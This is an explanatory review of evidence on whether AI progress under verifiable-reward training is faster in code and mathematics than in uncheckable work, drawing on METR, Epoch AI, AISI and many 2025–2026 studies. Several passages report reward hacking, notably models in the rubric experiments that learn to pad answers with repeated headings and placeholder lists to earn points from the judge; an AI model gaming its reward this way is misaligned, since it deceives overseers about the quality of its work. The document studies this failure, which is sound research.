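The mathematics benchmarks differ in difficulty, so Epoch AI needed a common scale. It assumed that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly with probability

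$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_j$ describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a question gets it right half the time. Estimating all these numbers together gives each model a single ability score, even if different models took different tests.

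Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, meaning a constant rate of progress. Another used one line for reasoning models and a separate line for all others. The remaining six allowed a single bend or steepening growth, up to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast poorly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to the models released before a cutoff (June 2024 for the Capabilities Index) and measured the forecast error over the next six months. Then it added one more release to the data and repeated the procedure. Its broad conclusions held across four ways of preparing the data, which included counting only record-setting models and counting all the main releases of three large developers.

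On three of the measures, the pair of lines gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The time horizon is on a logarithmic scale, so a line three times as steep means the horizon doubles in a third of the time. Several other steepening curves forecast almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI does not give a precise growth rate. It also warns that "reasoning model" is a loose label, because several changes in how developers trained and ran models came within a few months of each other.

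WeirdML V2 was the exception, since a single straight line fit its data best. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on the benchmark's setting, which allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The analysis could also have missed a change of pace, because it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. WeirdML V2 is a programming benchmark scored by a program, so if Epoch AI's explanation is right, progress on a checkable task failed to speed up because laboratories were not training for anything like it. That would fit Karpathy's view that progress depends on whether "labs care" as well as on whether a program can verify the result.

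Epoch AI cautions that the three measures on which progress sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify. Its study compares code and mathematics with their own past, so showing that writing, law or management advanced more slowly would require measures of those fields too.

### One yardstick for several fields

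The best-known comparison between fields is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025. METR chose nine existing benchmarks with public scores and tasks for which it could estimate how long people need, then converted the scores into time horizons.

Where only an overall percentage was public for a benchmark, METR assumed that difficulty rises with task length as it does in its own software tasks, where each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. If an agent succeeds at 30% of a set of two-minute tasks, its odds of failure are 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.3. Halving the task length about 1.4 times would bring the odds down to 1, a 50% success rate, so the horizon is about 45 seconds. If the true factor were 1.35 instead of 1.8, the horizon would be 17 seconds. METR therefore warns of large errors where it used this method, as it did for OSWorld,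 a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen.

The human times are also rough. For one set of mathematics problems, METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 questions. For competitive programming, he used the times he remembered from practising for job interviews.

METR found horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes for software, contest mathematics and science questions, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, about two years behind. One possible reason for the shorter horizons is inaccurate clicking, which occurred in more than 75% of a sample of failures in the original OSWorld study. This might not explain the equally poor results on WebArena, where agents can read the structure of a web page as text.

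Only self-driving was clearly slower, doubling about every 20 months. METR measured it by how far Tesla's system drove before a person took over, using data that drivers had collected. Drivers may turn the system on only where they expect it to work well, and METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla. A driving system is also a different product from a language model, so its slower progress is weak evidence about what language models gain from RLVR.

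The comparison therefore supports a large difference in level between software and computer use, but no clear difference in growth. Dwarkesh remarked that AI has improved much more slowly at operating ordinary software than at code, but a constant lag of two years would look much the same to a user. In every field that METR compared, answer keys, unit tests or some other recorded outcome determine success, so the study provides little evidence about work that no program can score.

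In August 2026, METR was still referring readers to this comparison on its regularly updated page of time horizons. In a note published around the start of that year, it also reported a time horizon of only about two minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at making coffee in the real world. Since then, separate studies have measured several other kinds of work, each on its own scale.

### Computer use and hacking in 2026

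By mid-2026 models could complete most of the old computer-use tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 longer tasks, which typically take a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the original tasks. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim on an old web portal, find the right amounts in disorganized receipts, respond to an email that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the new tasks.

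The score fell from 83.5% to 20.6% because the new tasks are harder, and a rough calculation suggests that progress was fast. If METR's assumption about length and difficulty holds, and every task in each benchmark takes that benchmark's typical time, the score on the old tasks implies a horizon of about 13 minutes and the score on the new ones about 20 minutes. METR's comparison put the horizon for computer use at roughly 2 minutes as of March 2025, about 50 times shorter than horizons of around 100 minutes. Growth from 2 minutes to between 13 and 20 in about 15 months means a doubling every four and a half to five and a half months. METR's software horizon grew somewhat faster, from 1 hour to about 12 in the year to February 2026, but neither estimate is precise enough to establish a difference. Length is also an imperfect guide to difficulty here, because *OSWorld 2.0* reports that tasks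 people find easy often remain hard for agents.

Computer use is fairly checkable. *OSWorld 2.0* scores the final state of the computer against about 27 checkpoints per task, and a language model's judgement accounts for only 11.5% of the total score. To make this possible, its developers built copies of 31 websites, including an email service, a bank and a team chat. Dwarkesh considered resettable copies like these laborious to build, and training could use similar ones.

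The scoring method also affects how fast progress appears to be. Claude Opus 4.8's 20.6% counts only tasks that it completed perfectly. With credit for each checkpoint, it scored 54.8%. If an agent has a 90% chance of passing each of 27 independent checkpoints, it completes 6% of tasks. At 95%, it completes 25%. The same improvement therefore quadruples the strict score but raises the lenient one by only five points. Later results may also use different sets of tasks. *RSIAgent* (2026), for instance, reports both kinds of score, but only for 82 tasks that run offline, from a version released in August.

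Growth in hacking ability is better documented. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of the exercises that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that by February AISI had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. It also reports that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded that trend.

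These figures are for a success rate of 80%, with each attempt limited to 2.5 million tokens. Without this limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Only six exercises would take an expert eight hours or more. Even with the limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time and Mythos Preview solved all six, so AISI cannot tell how far the newest models exceed the trend. The earlier estimate of 4.7 months is more robust, because leaving out any single model gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

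AISI applied the same 80% standard to METR's software data and found a doubling time of 4.2 months, so hacking and software have advanced at about the same pace. But hacking of this kind consists largely of reading and writing code, and a program can check whether a break-in worked. This makes it similar to the fields that RLVR favours, so it should also advance quickly if RLVR drives progress.

### Office work, judged by workers

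To find out whether other work lags, researchers need tasks that programs cannot score. In the largest attempt, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had 41 language models do more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and asked people with experience of the job to rate the results. A rating of 7 or more out of 9 meant that a manager could use the work without further edits.

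Computing and mathematical jobs did not stand out. The models' work was usable in 55.6% of cases in those jobs, compared with 49.8% in legal jobs, 61.0% in education and 63.9% in office administration. These percentages do not rank the models' skills, because the tasks differed between fields. The computing tasks would take a person 20 hours on average, and the administrative ones about three. The gains from older to newer models are more informative, and they were broadly similar across families of jobs, with only a few exceptions. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

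This is the most direct evidence against the claim that code and mathematics advanced faster, but the survey leaves out much of what RLVR trains. The models received all the information in the prompt and had to answer in 700 words or fewer. They could not open files, run programs or test their work, so the survey did not cover coding agents that write thousands of lines and repair them until the tests pass. Raters may also have overlooked bugs that a test would have caught. The data end in autumn 2025, before much of the progress on long programming tasks. At most, the survey suggests that computing had no special advantage in short written answers.

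Mertens and colleagues find that the length of task models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, compared with about four months for software in METR's data. Comparing these doubling times is misleading, and the 2.7 months is no evidence that office work is overtaking software, because task length has little effect on success in Mertens and colleagues' data. A tenfold longer task lowers the logarithm of the odds of success by only 0.27, against 1.08 in METR's data. A rise in the success rate from 60% to 70% over 15 months raises that logarithm by 0.44. When length has so little effect, this gain is equivalent to a 43-fold increase in task length at a given success rate, or one doubling every 2.8 months. With the larger effect in METR's data, the same gain would give one doubling every 11 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to describe progress by the change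 in success rates.

### Persuasion as a possible counterexample

No program can check whether an argument will change someone's mind, yet AI has become very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

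AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid preparation. AI also beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the fundraisers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

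Much of this advantage comes from volume. AI wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it only tied with champion debaters they had coached on its methods. That is still a very high level of performance, and AI reached it in a field without a checker.

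Among the people the researchers could survey again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 to 0.4. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on new donations.

Persuasion can be measured to some extent by subtracting a person's rating of their opinion before a conversation from their rating afterwards. A program can do the subtraction, but each pair of ratings requires a person and a conversation of about 14 minutes. A training run with as many attempts as R1-Zero's would need about 1.2 million hours of people's time. At the £12 an hour that participants received, that would cost about £15 million, which a large laboratory could afford. The greater obstacle may be noise, since it is hard to tell from one person's change of opinion which sentence caused it.

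Developers have cheaper ways to make models persuasive that don't require a checker. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes experiments in which researchers trained models to imitate persuasive dialogues, used a reward model to pick the reply most likely to persuade, or did both. In those experiments, small open models trained for persuasion could rival much larger ones, and this training increased persuasiveness more than making the models larger did.

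So persuasion is a counterexample to the idea that AI excels only where a program can check the work. It is harder to say whether it also contradicts the claim that AI advances fastest in code and mathematics. Hackenburg and colleagues note that early AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people, and that one system could not match the professional debaters it faced. AI has clearly improved since then, but the earlier studies used different tasks and opponents, so they do not give a rate of improvement that can be compared with a doubling time in software.

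### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Results in biology differ between written and physical work. In 2022, the best models scored 40% lower than experts with doctorates on AISI's open-ended biology questions, but in 2025 they scored 60% higher. In another AISI study, non-experts with access to AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol as non-experts with only the internet.

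*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices carry out experiments. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions trying to learn a sequence of standard techniques. Half could use the best available models from three developers, and the other half could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference too small to show that either group did better.

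Because so few finished, the researchers pooled the results of all the tasks afterwards. They estimate that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI reduces success, to 2.62. The AI group also tended to get further through each task. Growing cells went best, with 68.8% of the AI group succeeding against 55.3% of the other group. When participants had to order specific pieces of DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

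The outcomes here were objective, such as whether cells stayed alive, but learning them could take weeks. Such slow checks make training difficult, so the weak result fits the argument that the speed of checking matters. It also fits other explanations, since text conveys the skill of handling a pipette poorly, and the trial measured what novices could do with a model's help rather than what the model itself can do. The experiment also tested only the models of a single summer, so it cannot show how quickly, if at all, their usefulness in a laboratory was rising.

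### What is cheap to check is cheap to measure

Calculating a growth rate requires at least two measurements on the same scale, and the time and money each measurement takes depend heavily on who has to judge the work. METR evaluates a model with about 1,000 automatically scored runs, which could in theory finish in a day but usually take one to two weeks. The persuasion experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and needed thousands of participants, as well as fundraisers paid £140 an hour. The biology trial occupied a laboratory for eight weeks, and its results appeared half a year later. Researchers can repeat METR's kind of test for most important new models, but few could repeat the other two that often.

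| Evidence | Who or what judges success | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's four measures | Mostly programs | From 2023 or earlier to early 2026 |
| METR's comparison of fields | Answer keys, tests, drivers taking over | Several years, to mid-2025 |
| AISI's hacking exercises | Programs | Since late 2024 for the 4.7-month estimate |
| *OSWorld 2.0* | Programs, with a model for 11.5% of the score | One date |
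| Survey by Mertens and colleagues | Experienced workers | Mid-2024 to autumn 2025 |
| Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues | Participants' opinions and donations | No growth rate |
| Trial by Hong and colleagues | Results in the laboratory | One summer |

Apart from the survey of job tasks and part of the driving data, every growth rate in the table comes from work that a program can score. Those rates don't show whether AI has improved at negotiating, teaching or managing people. METR says its benchmarks barely test the main skills of managers and nurses, the two most common well-paid occupations in the United States.

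The choice of tasks within a field may also exaggerate growth. According to METR's note on the limits of its method, benchmark developers mostly write tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage in one or two years. In any field with benchmarks, scores on such tasks will therefore tend to rise soon after publication, while fields where nobody expects progress may never get a benchmark. Quality control may also exaggerate growth, because it leaves tasks that are clearer and more reliably scored than most work. When METR (2026) revised its task suite in January, it changed or removed tasks mainly for good reasons: they were confusing, easy to reward-hack or wrongly scored.

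METR observes in the same note that anything a program can grade, including a benchmark, can serve as an environment for reinforcement learning. To avoid overestimating how well models do in practice, a benchmark's developers would have to build more realistic tasks than the laboratories use for training, which is hard. Models are therefore likely to have practised on similar tasks, even if the test questions never leaked. Part of the measured improvement in code and mathematics may be specific to well-specified, automatically graded tasks, in which case models have improved less on messier versions of the same work.

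The evidence that code and mathematics advanced faster than other work is therefore weaker than the evidence that their own progress sped up. By several measures, progress in both accelerated when reasoning models arrived. The level reached in software was also tens of times higher than in computer use. But computer use seems to have grown at a similar rate, and the one large survey of work judged by people found similar gains across occupations, though only in short written answers. A better test would give successive models the same long assignments in fields such as programming, law and teaching, let them use the tools of each trade, and have practitioners judge all the results without relying on automatic scores. Programming would then lose the advantage of being easy to measure, and any faster growth that remained would be much stronger evidence that it had advanced faster than other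 work.

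## Whether the gains carry over to work that cannot be checked

Laboratories train their models on many subjects at once, so when a model improves at both mathematics and legal work, researchers cannot conclude that one gain caused the other. They can test this more directly by training a model on checkable tasks from a single subject and comparing its scores in other subjects before and after. If it improves on kinds of task it was not trained on, the gain has transferred.

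If the gains carry over widely, RLVR will also improve work that has no checker, and a developer who trains an AI only on formal proofs might end up with a system that is good at many other things. If little carries over, developers who want better essays, advice or research plans will need a different reward for that work.

### Training on one subject, testing on others

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models that had gone through reinforcement learning, most of them on mathematics or code, with the models they started from. The 16 benchmarks covered mathematics, code and "knowledge-intensive reasoning", meaning questions about medicine, law, finance and tables of facts. On average, the models gained 2.9 points in the domains they had trained on and lost 3.2 points in the others.

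Three of the 18 models account for all of that average loss. Each lost more than 23 points, while the other 15 gained 1.3 points on average. Still, 12 of the 18 did worse outside their training domains, and the median model lost about 2.5 points.

Because the 18 models differ in many ways, the team also ran an experiment. It trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters three separate times with GRPO, each time on 40,000 problems from a single domain (mathematics, code or knowledge questions). Training on mathematics raised the model's mathematics scores by 3.1 points and also improved its code. Training on knowledge questions improved its mathematics too. All three runs lowered its scores on knowledge questions, including the run that used those questions for training.

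Hu and colleagues conclude that gains spread between domains with similar patterns of reasoning, such as mathematics and code. They suggest that the looser reasoning of law or medicine includes the stricter kind. That could explain why training on knowledge questions helped with mathematics, but not why it failed to help with other knowledge questions.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found more transfer in Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model with 14 billion parameters. They trained it on one set of mathematics problems in two ways. One used GRPO to reward correct final answers, and the other trained the model to imitate a larger model's correct solutions. The table gives average scores on three groups of four tests.

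| Tests | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning (conversation, instructions, common sense, invented facts) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The table has 51.0 where the paper prints 60.0, because 51.0 is the average of the four scores the paper lists.) The model learned nearly as much mathematics from imitation as from reinforcement learning, but imitation more than halved its score on the non-reasoning tests.

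The later conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes the difference to on-policy training, in which a model learns from text it has written itself. On-policy training helped whether the model learned from rewards or from examples. A model's own attempts are already fairly probable under its current parameters, so learning from them changes the rest of its behaviour less. Huan and colleagues found that imitation moved the model's token probabilities much further from the base model's than reinforcement learning did, on both reasoning and non-reasoning tasks.

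### Why the two studies disagree

Model size may not explain the difference in results, even though Huan and colleagues' model was nine times larger. When Hu and colleagues compared smaller and larger versions of the same models, the larger ones gained more inside their training domains without a matching gain outside. Replacing the GRPO training algorithm with DAPO also made little difference.

The difference in starting models is a better explanation. Hu and colleagues excluded models that had only been pre-trained, because they wanted ones that could already follow instructions. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model had even learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Huan and colleagues started from a pure base model, which still had to learn to answer the question and to reason before answering. These habits help on almost any test, whatever subject the model learns them from. When Hu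 and colleagues started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct instead, the result outside mathematics changed from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 1.4, although the gap between mathematics and the rest stayed at about 5 points.

The scores on ACPBench, a test of planning, support this explanation. Qwen3-14B-Base scored 10.7%, which reinforcement learning raised to 65.4% and two versions of imitation raised to 68.6% and 69.3%. Since all three training methods produced nearly the same jump, the base model probably struggled more with the form of the test than with planning. ACPBench accounts for about two thirds of the reinforcement-learning model's gain in other reasoning, but the model still improved clearly on the remaining three tests, by 9.5 points on average.

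ACPBench also distorts the index that Huan and colleagues use to measure transfer:

$$\mathrm{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average relative gain on other tests}}{\text{average relative gain in mathematics}}.$$

A relative gain is the gain divided by the base model's score, so a test with a very low starting score can dominate the average. One model trained by imitation became worse at two of the four tests of other reasoning, yet its index for that category was 741, compared with 80 for the reinforcement-learning model.

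Scores can also jump when a model learns nothing except where to write its answer. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) describes a base model that answered "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s". The version trained with RLVR put the letter B in a box. Both were right, but a scoring program that looks only for a box counts the first as wrong. Hu and colleagues' results may have a similar problem. One of the three models with very large losses was a finance model whose starting model had scored only 3.3% on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions with the answers yes, no and maybe. Guessing would score about a third, so the program probably failed to find most of the answers.

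Mathematics problems may teach a model to reason carefully, but they contain none of the medicine or law that Hu and colleagues' tests require. A program can mark nearly all the tests in both studies using stored answers or rules, so these tests measure transfer to other subjects rather than to work that no program can mark.

### From mathematics to conversation

Yin, Fu and colleagues tested that second kind of transfer in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026). They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter base model on 5,000 prompts each, varying the type of prompt and the source of the reward independently. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from many subjects with short reference answers, or ordinary chat requests. The reward came from either a checker or a reward model trained on human preferences.

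AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure conversational ability. In both, another language model compares the answers with those of a reference model, and AlpacaEval 2 also corrects for answer length. The table gives the main results as percentages.

| Training | MATH-500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
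| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics with a checker improved conversation, producing about 45% of the gain from chat training on AlpacaEval 2 and about 70% on Arena-Hard. Part of this improvement probably came from the base model learning to answer at all, because 1,000 chat prompts were enough to reach 34.8% on AlpacaEval 2. More checkable training did not seem to close the gap with chat training. General-Reasoner, a model of the same size that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, scored 30.3%.

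More surprisingly, training on chat, without any reference answers, improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics did. This fits Yue and colleagues' view that RLVR mostly brings out what a base model can already do. The model trained with a checker did better on MBPP, a set of basic programming tasks, scoring 61.1% against 56.4% for the chat-trained model. In mathematics it had a visible advantage only on the hardest problems, solving 14.3% of recent AIME problems against 11.7%. Problems at the edge of a model's ability matter most at the frontier, so the near-tie on easier tests is weak evidence about whether a frontier laboratory could do without checkers.

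Only a language model judged these conversations, and the reward model could favor the same kinds of answers. When Yin and colleagues had a second language model judge some of the answers again, the mathematics-trained model's score on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 29.9% to 8.9%, and the chat-trained model's fell from 61.2% to 21.9%. The chat-trained model still scored higher, but its lead shrank from 31.3 points to 13, so the order of the two models is more reliable than the size of the gap.

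*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) reports the same imbalance. Models trained only on mathematics averaged 22.6 on open-ended tasks, compared with 30.7 for models trained on a mixture. Training only on open-ended tasks also improved mathematics. A developer can combine the two kinds of training. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, using the checker first and the reward model afterwards gave the highest MATH-500 score, 83.2%, and kept Arena-Hard at 80.3%. DeepSeek used the same order for R1.

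### What small models can show

The models in these experiments have between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. The training was also short. Each of Yin and colleagues' runs took 20 to 27 hours of processor time, several thousand times less than R1, and their model could not write a long chain of reasoning. Researchers can isolate a cause by repeating small runs with one thing changed, but they can't learn from them what a model would gain from months of training on thousands of different environments.

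Broader training could change the result in either direction. A model that practises on many kinds of task may learn to plan, look for its own mistakes or ask for missing information, skills that are useful everywhere. But Hu and colleagues found that the gap between trained and untrained domains widened as training went on, before levelling off.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) introduced GURU, a broader training set of 92,000 examples in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and reasoning about tables, and used it to train models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. In mathematics, code and science, which pre-training covers well, reinforcement learning mainly drew out existing knowledge, while in the less familiar domains it was more likely to build new reasoning ability, much as NVIDIA's ProRL found with logic puzzles.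 All six domains have checkable answers, however, so the study did not test whether the gains carry over to work that cannot be checked.

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes further training of a larger model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 expert-built coding tasks. The model improved by 4.7 to 20 points on six outside benchmarks, including two that ran it in software it had never trained with, so the gains did not depend on the exact format of the training tasks. But all six benchmarks test coding, and the model's behaviour changed in ways that the training tasks and reward favoured.

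### Extending the reward to other work

Developers don't need to wait for transfer if they can reward open-ended work directly. The method closest to RLVR uses a small language model instead of a program to compare answers. General-Reasoner's checker has 1.5 billion parameters. It receives a question, the final answer from an attempt and a reference answer, and returns 1 if the answers match, 0 if they don't and −0.5 if the attempt contains no final answer. Such a checker can accept a correct answer in different words, which makes questions in business or history usable for training. But each question still needs a short correct answer for reference, and the checker evaluates only the final answer in a response. When Yin and colleagues trained with this checker, their model reached 35.1% on AlpacaEval 2, far below the 61.2% from chat training.

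For longer responses, *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* derives the reward from complete reference answers. One part of the reward scores content and another scores style. The content part uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of items that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. Removing the content part lowered the average score on open-ended tests from 31.1 to 18.1, while removing the style part lowered it only to 28.3. But a good answer may have little in common with the reference, so an essay with a better argument could score lower than a close paraphrase of the reference.

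A rubric avoids this by listing what a good response should do. In July 2025, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, proposed rubrics as a way to take reinforcement learning beyond tasks with one correct answer. A language model acts as judge. It reads the prompt, the response and a list of $K$ criteria, and marks each criterion $k$ as met ($s_k = 1$) or not met ($s_k = 0$). If $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

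$$R = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k s_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k}.$$

Suppose a patient describes chest pain. A rubric might give 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking about medication and 2 for clear language. A response that does everything except ask about medication earns 7 out of 10.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways that training with a rubric can fail. The judge may give credit for criteria that the response doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something that matters. A stronger judge helps with the first problem but not the second. Even strong judges using a rubric sometimes preferred responses that judges without one rated worse overall.

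Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Chasing the Tail* that training goes wrong mainly when the reward doesn't distinguish excellent responses from merely great ones. In mathematics, a developer whose model has mastered one set of problems can move on to harder ones, and the checker works as well as before. But with essays or medical advice, the judge has to make finer distinctions as the model improves.

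### How training wears out a rubric

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked this failure during training in an experiment at Scale AI, which the company presented in September 2026. For *Rubric Dropout*, they trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, using a cheap language model as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger model also graded the trained models' responses to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, too much to use on every attempt.

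On the medical questions, the two judges' scores rose together at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On the scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. A judge that was always too strict or too generous by the same amount could not produce this pattern, because its scores would still rise and fall with the quality of the responses.

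Many rubrics contained general criteria such as "well-organized", so a fixed layout could earn points on every question, and the model learned to produce one. Late in training, its responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every response to the scientific questions ran to the maximum length.

Rubric dropout removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick earns points every time. All attempts at the same prompt face the same remaining criteria so that GRPO can compare their scores. With half the criteria removed, the score on the scientific questions fell by 16.4 points from its peak instead of 21.5. Near-duplicates among the criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all reward tidy formatting and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear at once only 12.5% of the time. Removing similar criteria as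 a group raises that to 50%, and it gave better results in the experiments.

Dropout slowed the decline but hardly changed the peak, which on the medical questions was 31.5% with dropout and 31.2% without. A developer able to run occasional tests with the stronger judge could get a similar result by stopping training near the peak. The rubric and judge therefore limited how much the model could learn in these runs, and more training did not help. In RLVR, a model can usually keep improving for longer, because an answer that matches the stored one remains correct however long training lasts.

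Better methods may raise the limit. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) changes the criteria during training and has the judge compare pairs of attempts instead of scoring each one separately. Human readers preferred the trained model's creative writing to the base model's 70.5% of the time. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) turns open-ended tasks into a problem of telling identities apart, which has a checkable answer, and reports gains in summaries and creative writing. These results show that open-ended work can improve without a conventional checker, but not how long it would keep improving.

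### Anthropic and Toby Ord on the shape of progress

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* claimed that every capability the company can measure "has so far followed the same curve", including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. But the philosopher Toby Ord expects tasks that cannot be checked to follow a different curve with a lower plateau.

The best support for Anthropic's claim is a measure of how often its coding agent succeeds at tasks set by its own staff. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But another copy of Claude judges success by whether the user had to make corrections, so a session could count as a success if the user overlooked a mistake.

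These tasks may also be easier to check than "open-ended" suggests. In Anthropic's example, an upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. With little guidance from an engineer, Claude took about two hours to find the setting responsible, reproduce the crash and confirm a fix. Although it was unclear at first how to find the answer, anyone could check the result by seeing whether the jobs still crashed.

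Another of Anthropic's measures comes closer to testing judgement. The company found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and had different models suggest a next step. A judge given the outcome of each session preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 points. Anthropic acknowledges that it chose moments when the human decision could have been better, so the test doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, but it is some evidence that Claude's judgement improved. The company also says large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose which goals to pursue.

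Ord's forecast and Anthropic's observation could both be right, because curves with different plateaus can look alike for a long time. Let a success rate start at $y_0$, grow at an initial rate determined by $k$ and level off at $L$:

$$y(t) = \frac{L}{1 + \left(\frac{L}{y_0} - 1\right)e^{-kt}}.$$

If two abilities both start at 2% and have the same $k$, but the first levels off at 100% and the second at 50%, their scores are close early on. When the first reaches 17%, the second is at 15%, a difference that most benchmarks could not detect. By the time the first reaches 67%, the second is at 40%, and the gap is clear.

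If Anthropic's 76% figure is accurate, any plateau for that kind of work must be higher. The figure is much weaker evidence about choosing a research direction or judging an original argument, for which the company has no comparable measure. The rubric experiments give Ord some support, because the stronger judge's score peaked while the training judge's score was still rising. But the models were small, and all were trained against the same fixed judge. Anthropic acknowledges that its rising trends may turn out to be S-curves, though it considers this unlikely.

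### Progress that a pass mark can hide

People who use AI for research often report that its ideas are still not good enough to use. Models may have stopped improving at this work, or they may be improving but not yet producing results that anyone would accept. In a small experiment from August 2026, a researcher gave 12 models from three years of development three attempts each at the same research task and scored every attempt against 14 requirements.

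The task was to reproduce an experiment from *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. A small image classifier sees only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Two players take turns choosing which pixels to reveal. One argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. A correct reproduction needs both the classifier and a program that searches for good moves.

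The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed on a pass-or-fail basis, so the ability seemed to arrive all at once. GPT-3.5 could define the classifier but not train it properly, and GPT-4o still got the search wrong. OpenAI's o1 built a genuine search in one of its three attempts. The programs from o3 looked mostly correct but contained subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the dishonest player cooperate with the honest one. Most attempts by GPT-5 and its successors succeeded, including all three by GPT-5.6. As with the checkpoints in *OSWorld 2.0*, the strict score hid partial progress because a single missed requirement fails the whole attempt.

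The researcher also concludes that some tasks may seem uncheckable only because current models are bad at them. In 2023 this task would have looked unsuitable for verifiable rewards, because every attempt was so far from correct that a checker could not have distinguished between them. Once models could write partial solutions, the same 14 requirements separated better attempts from worse ones, as GRPO requires.

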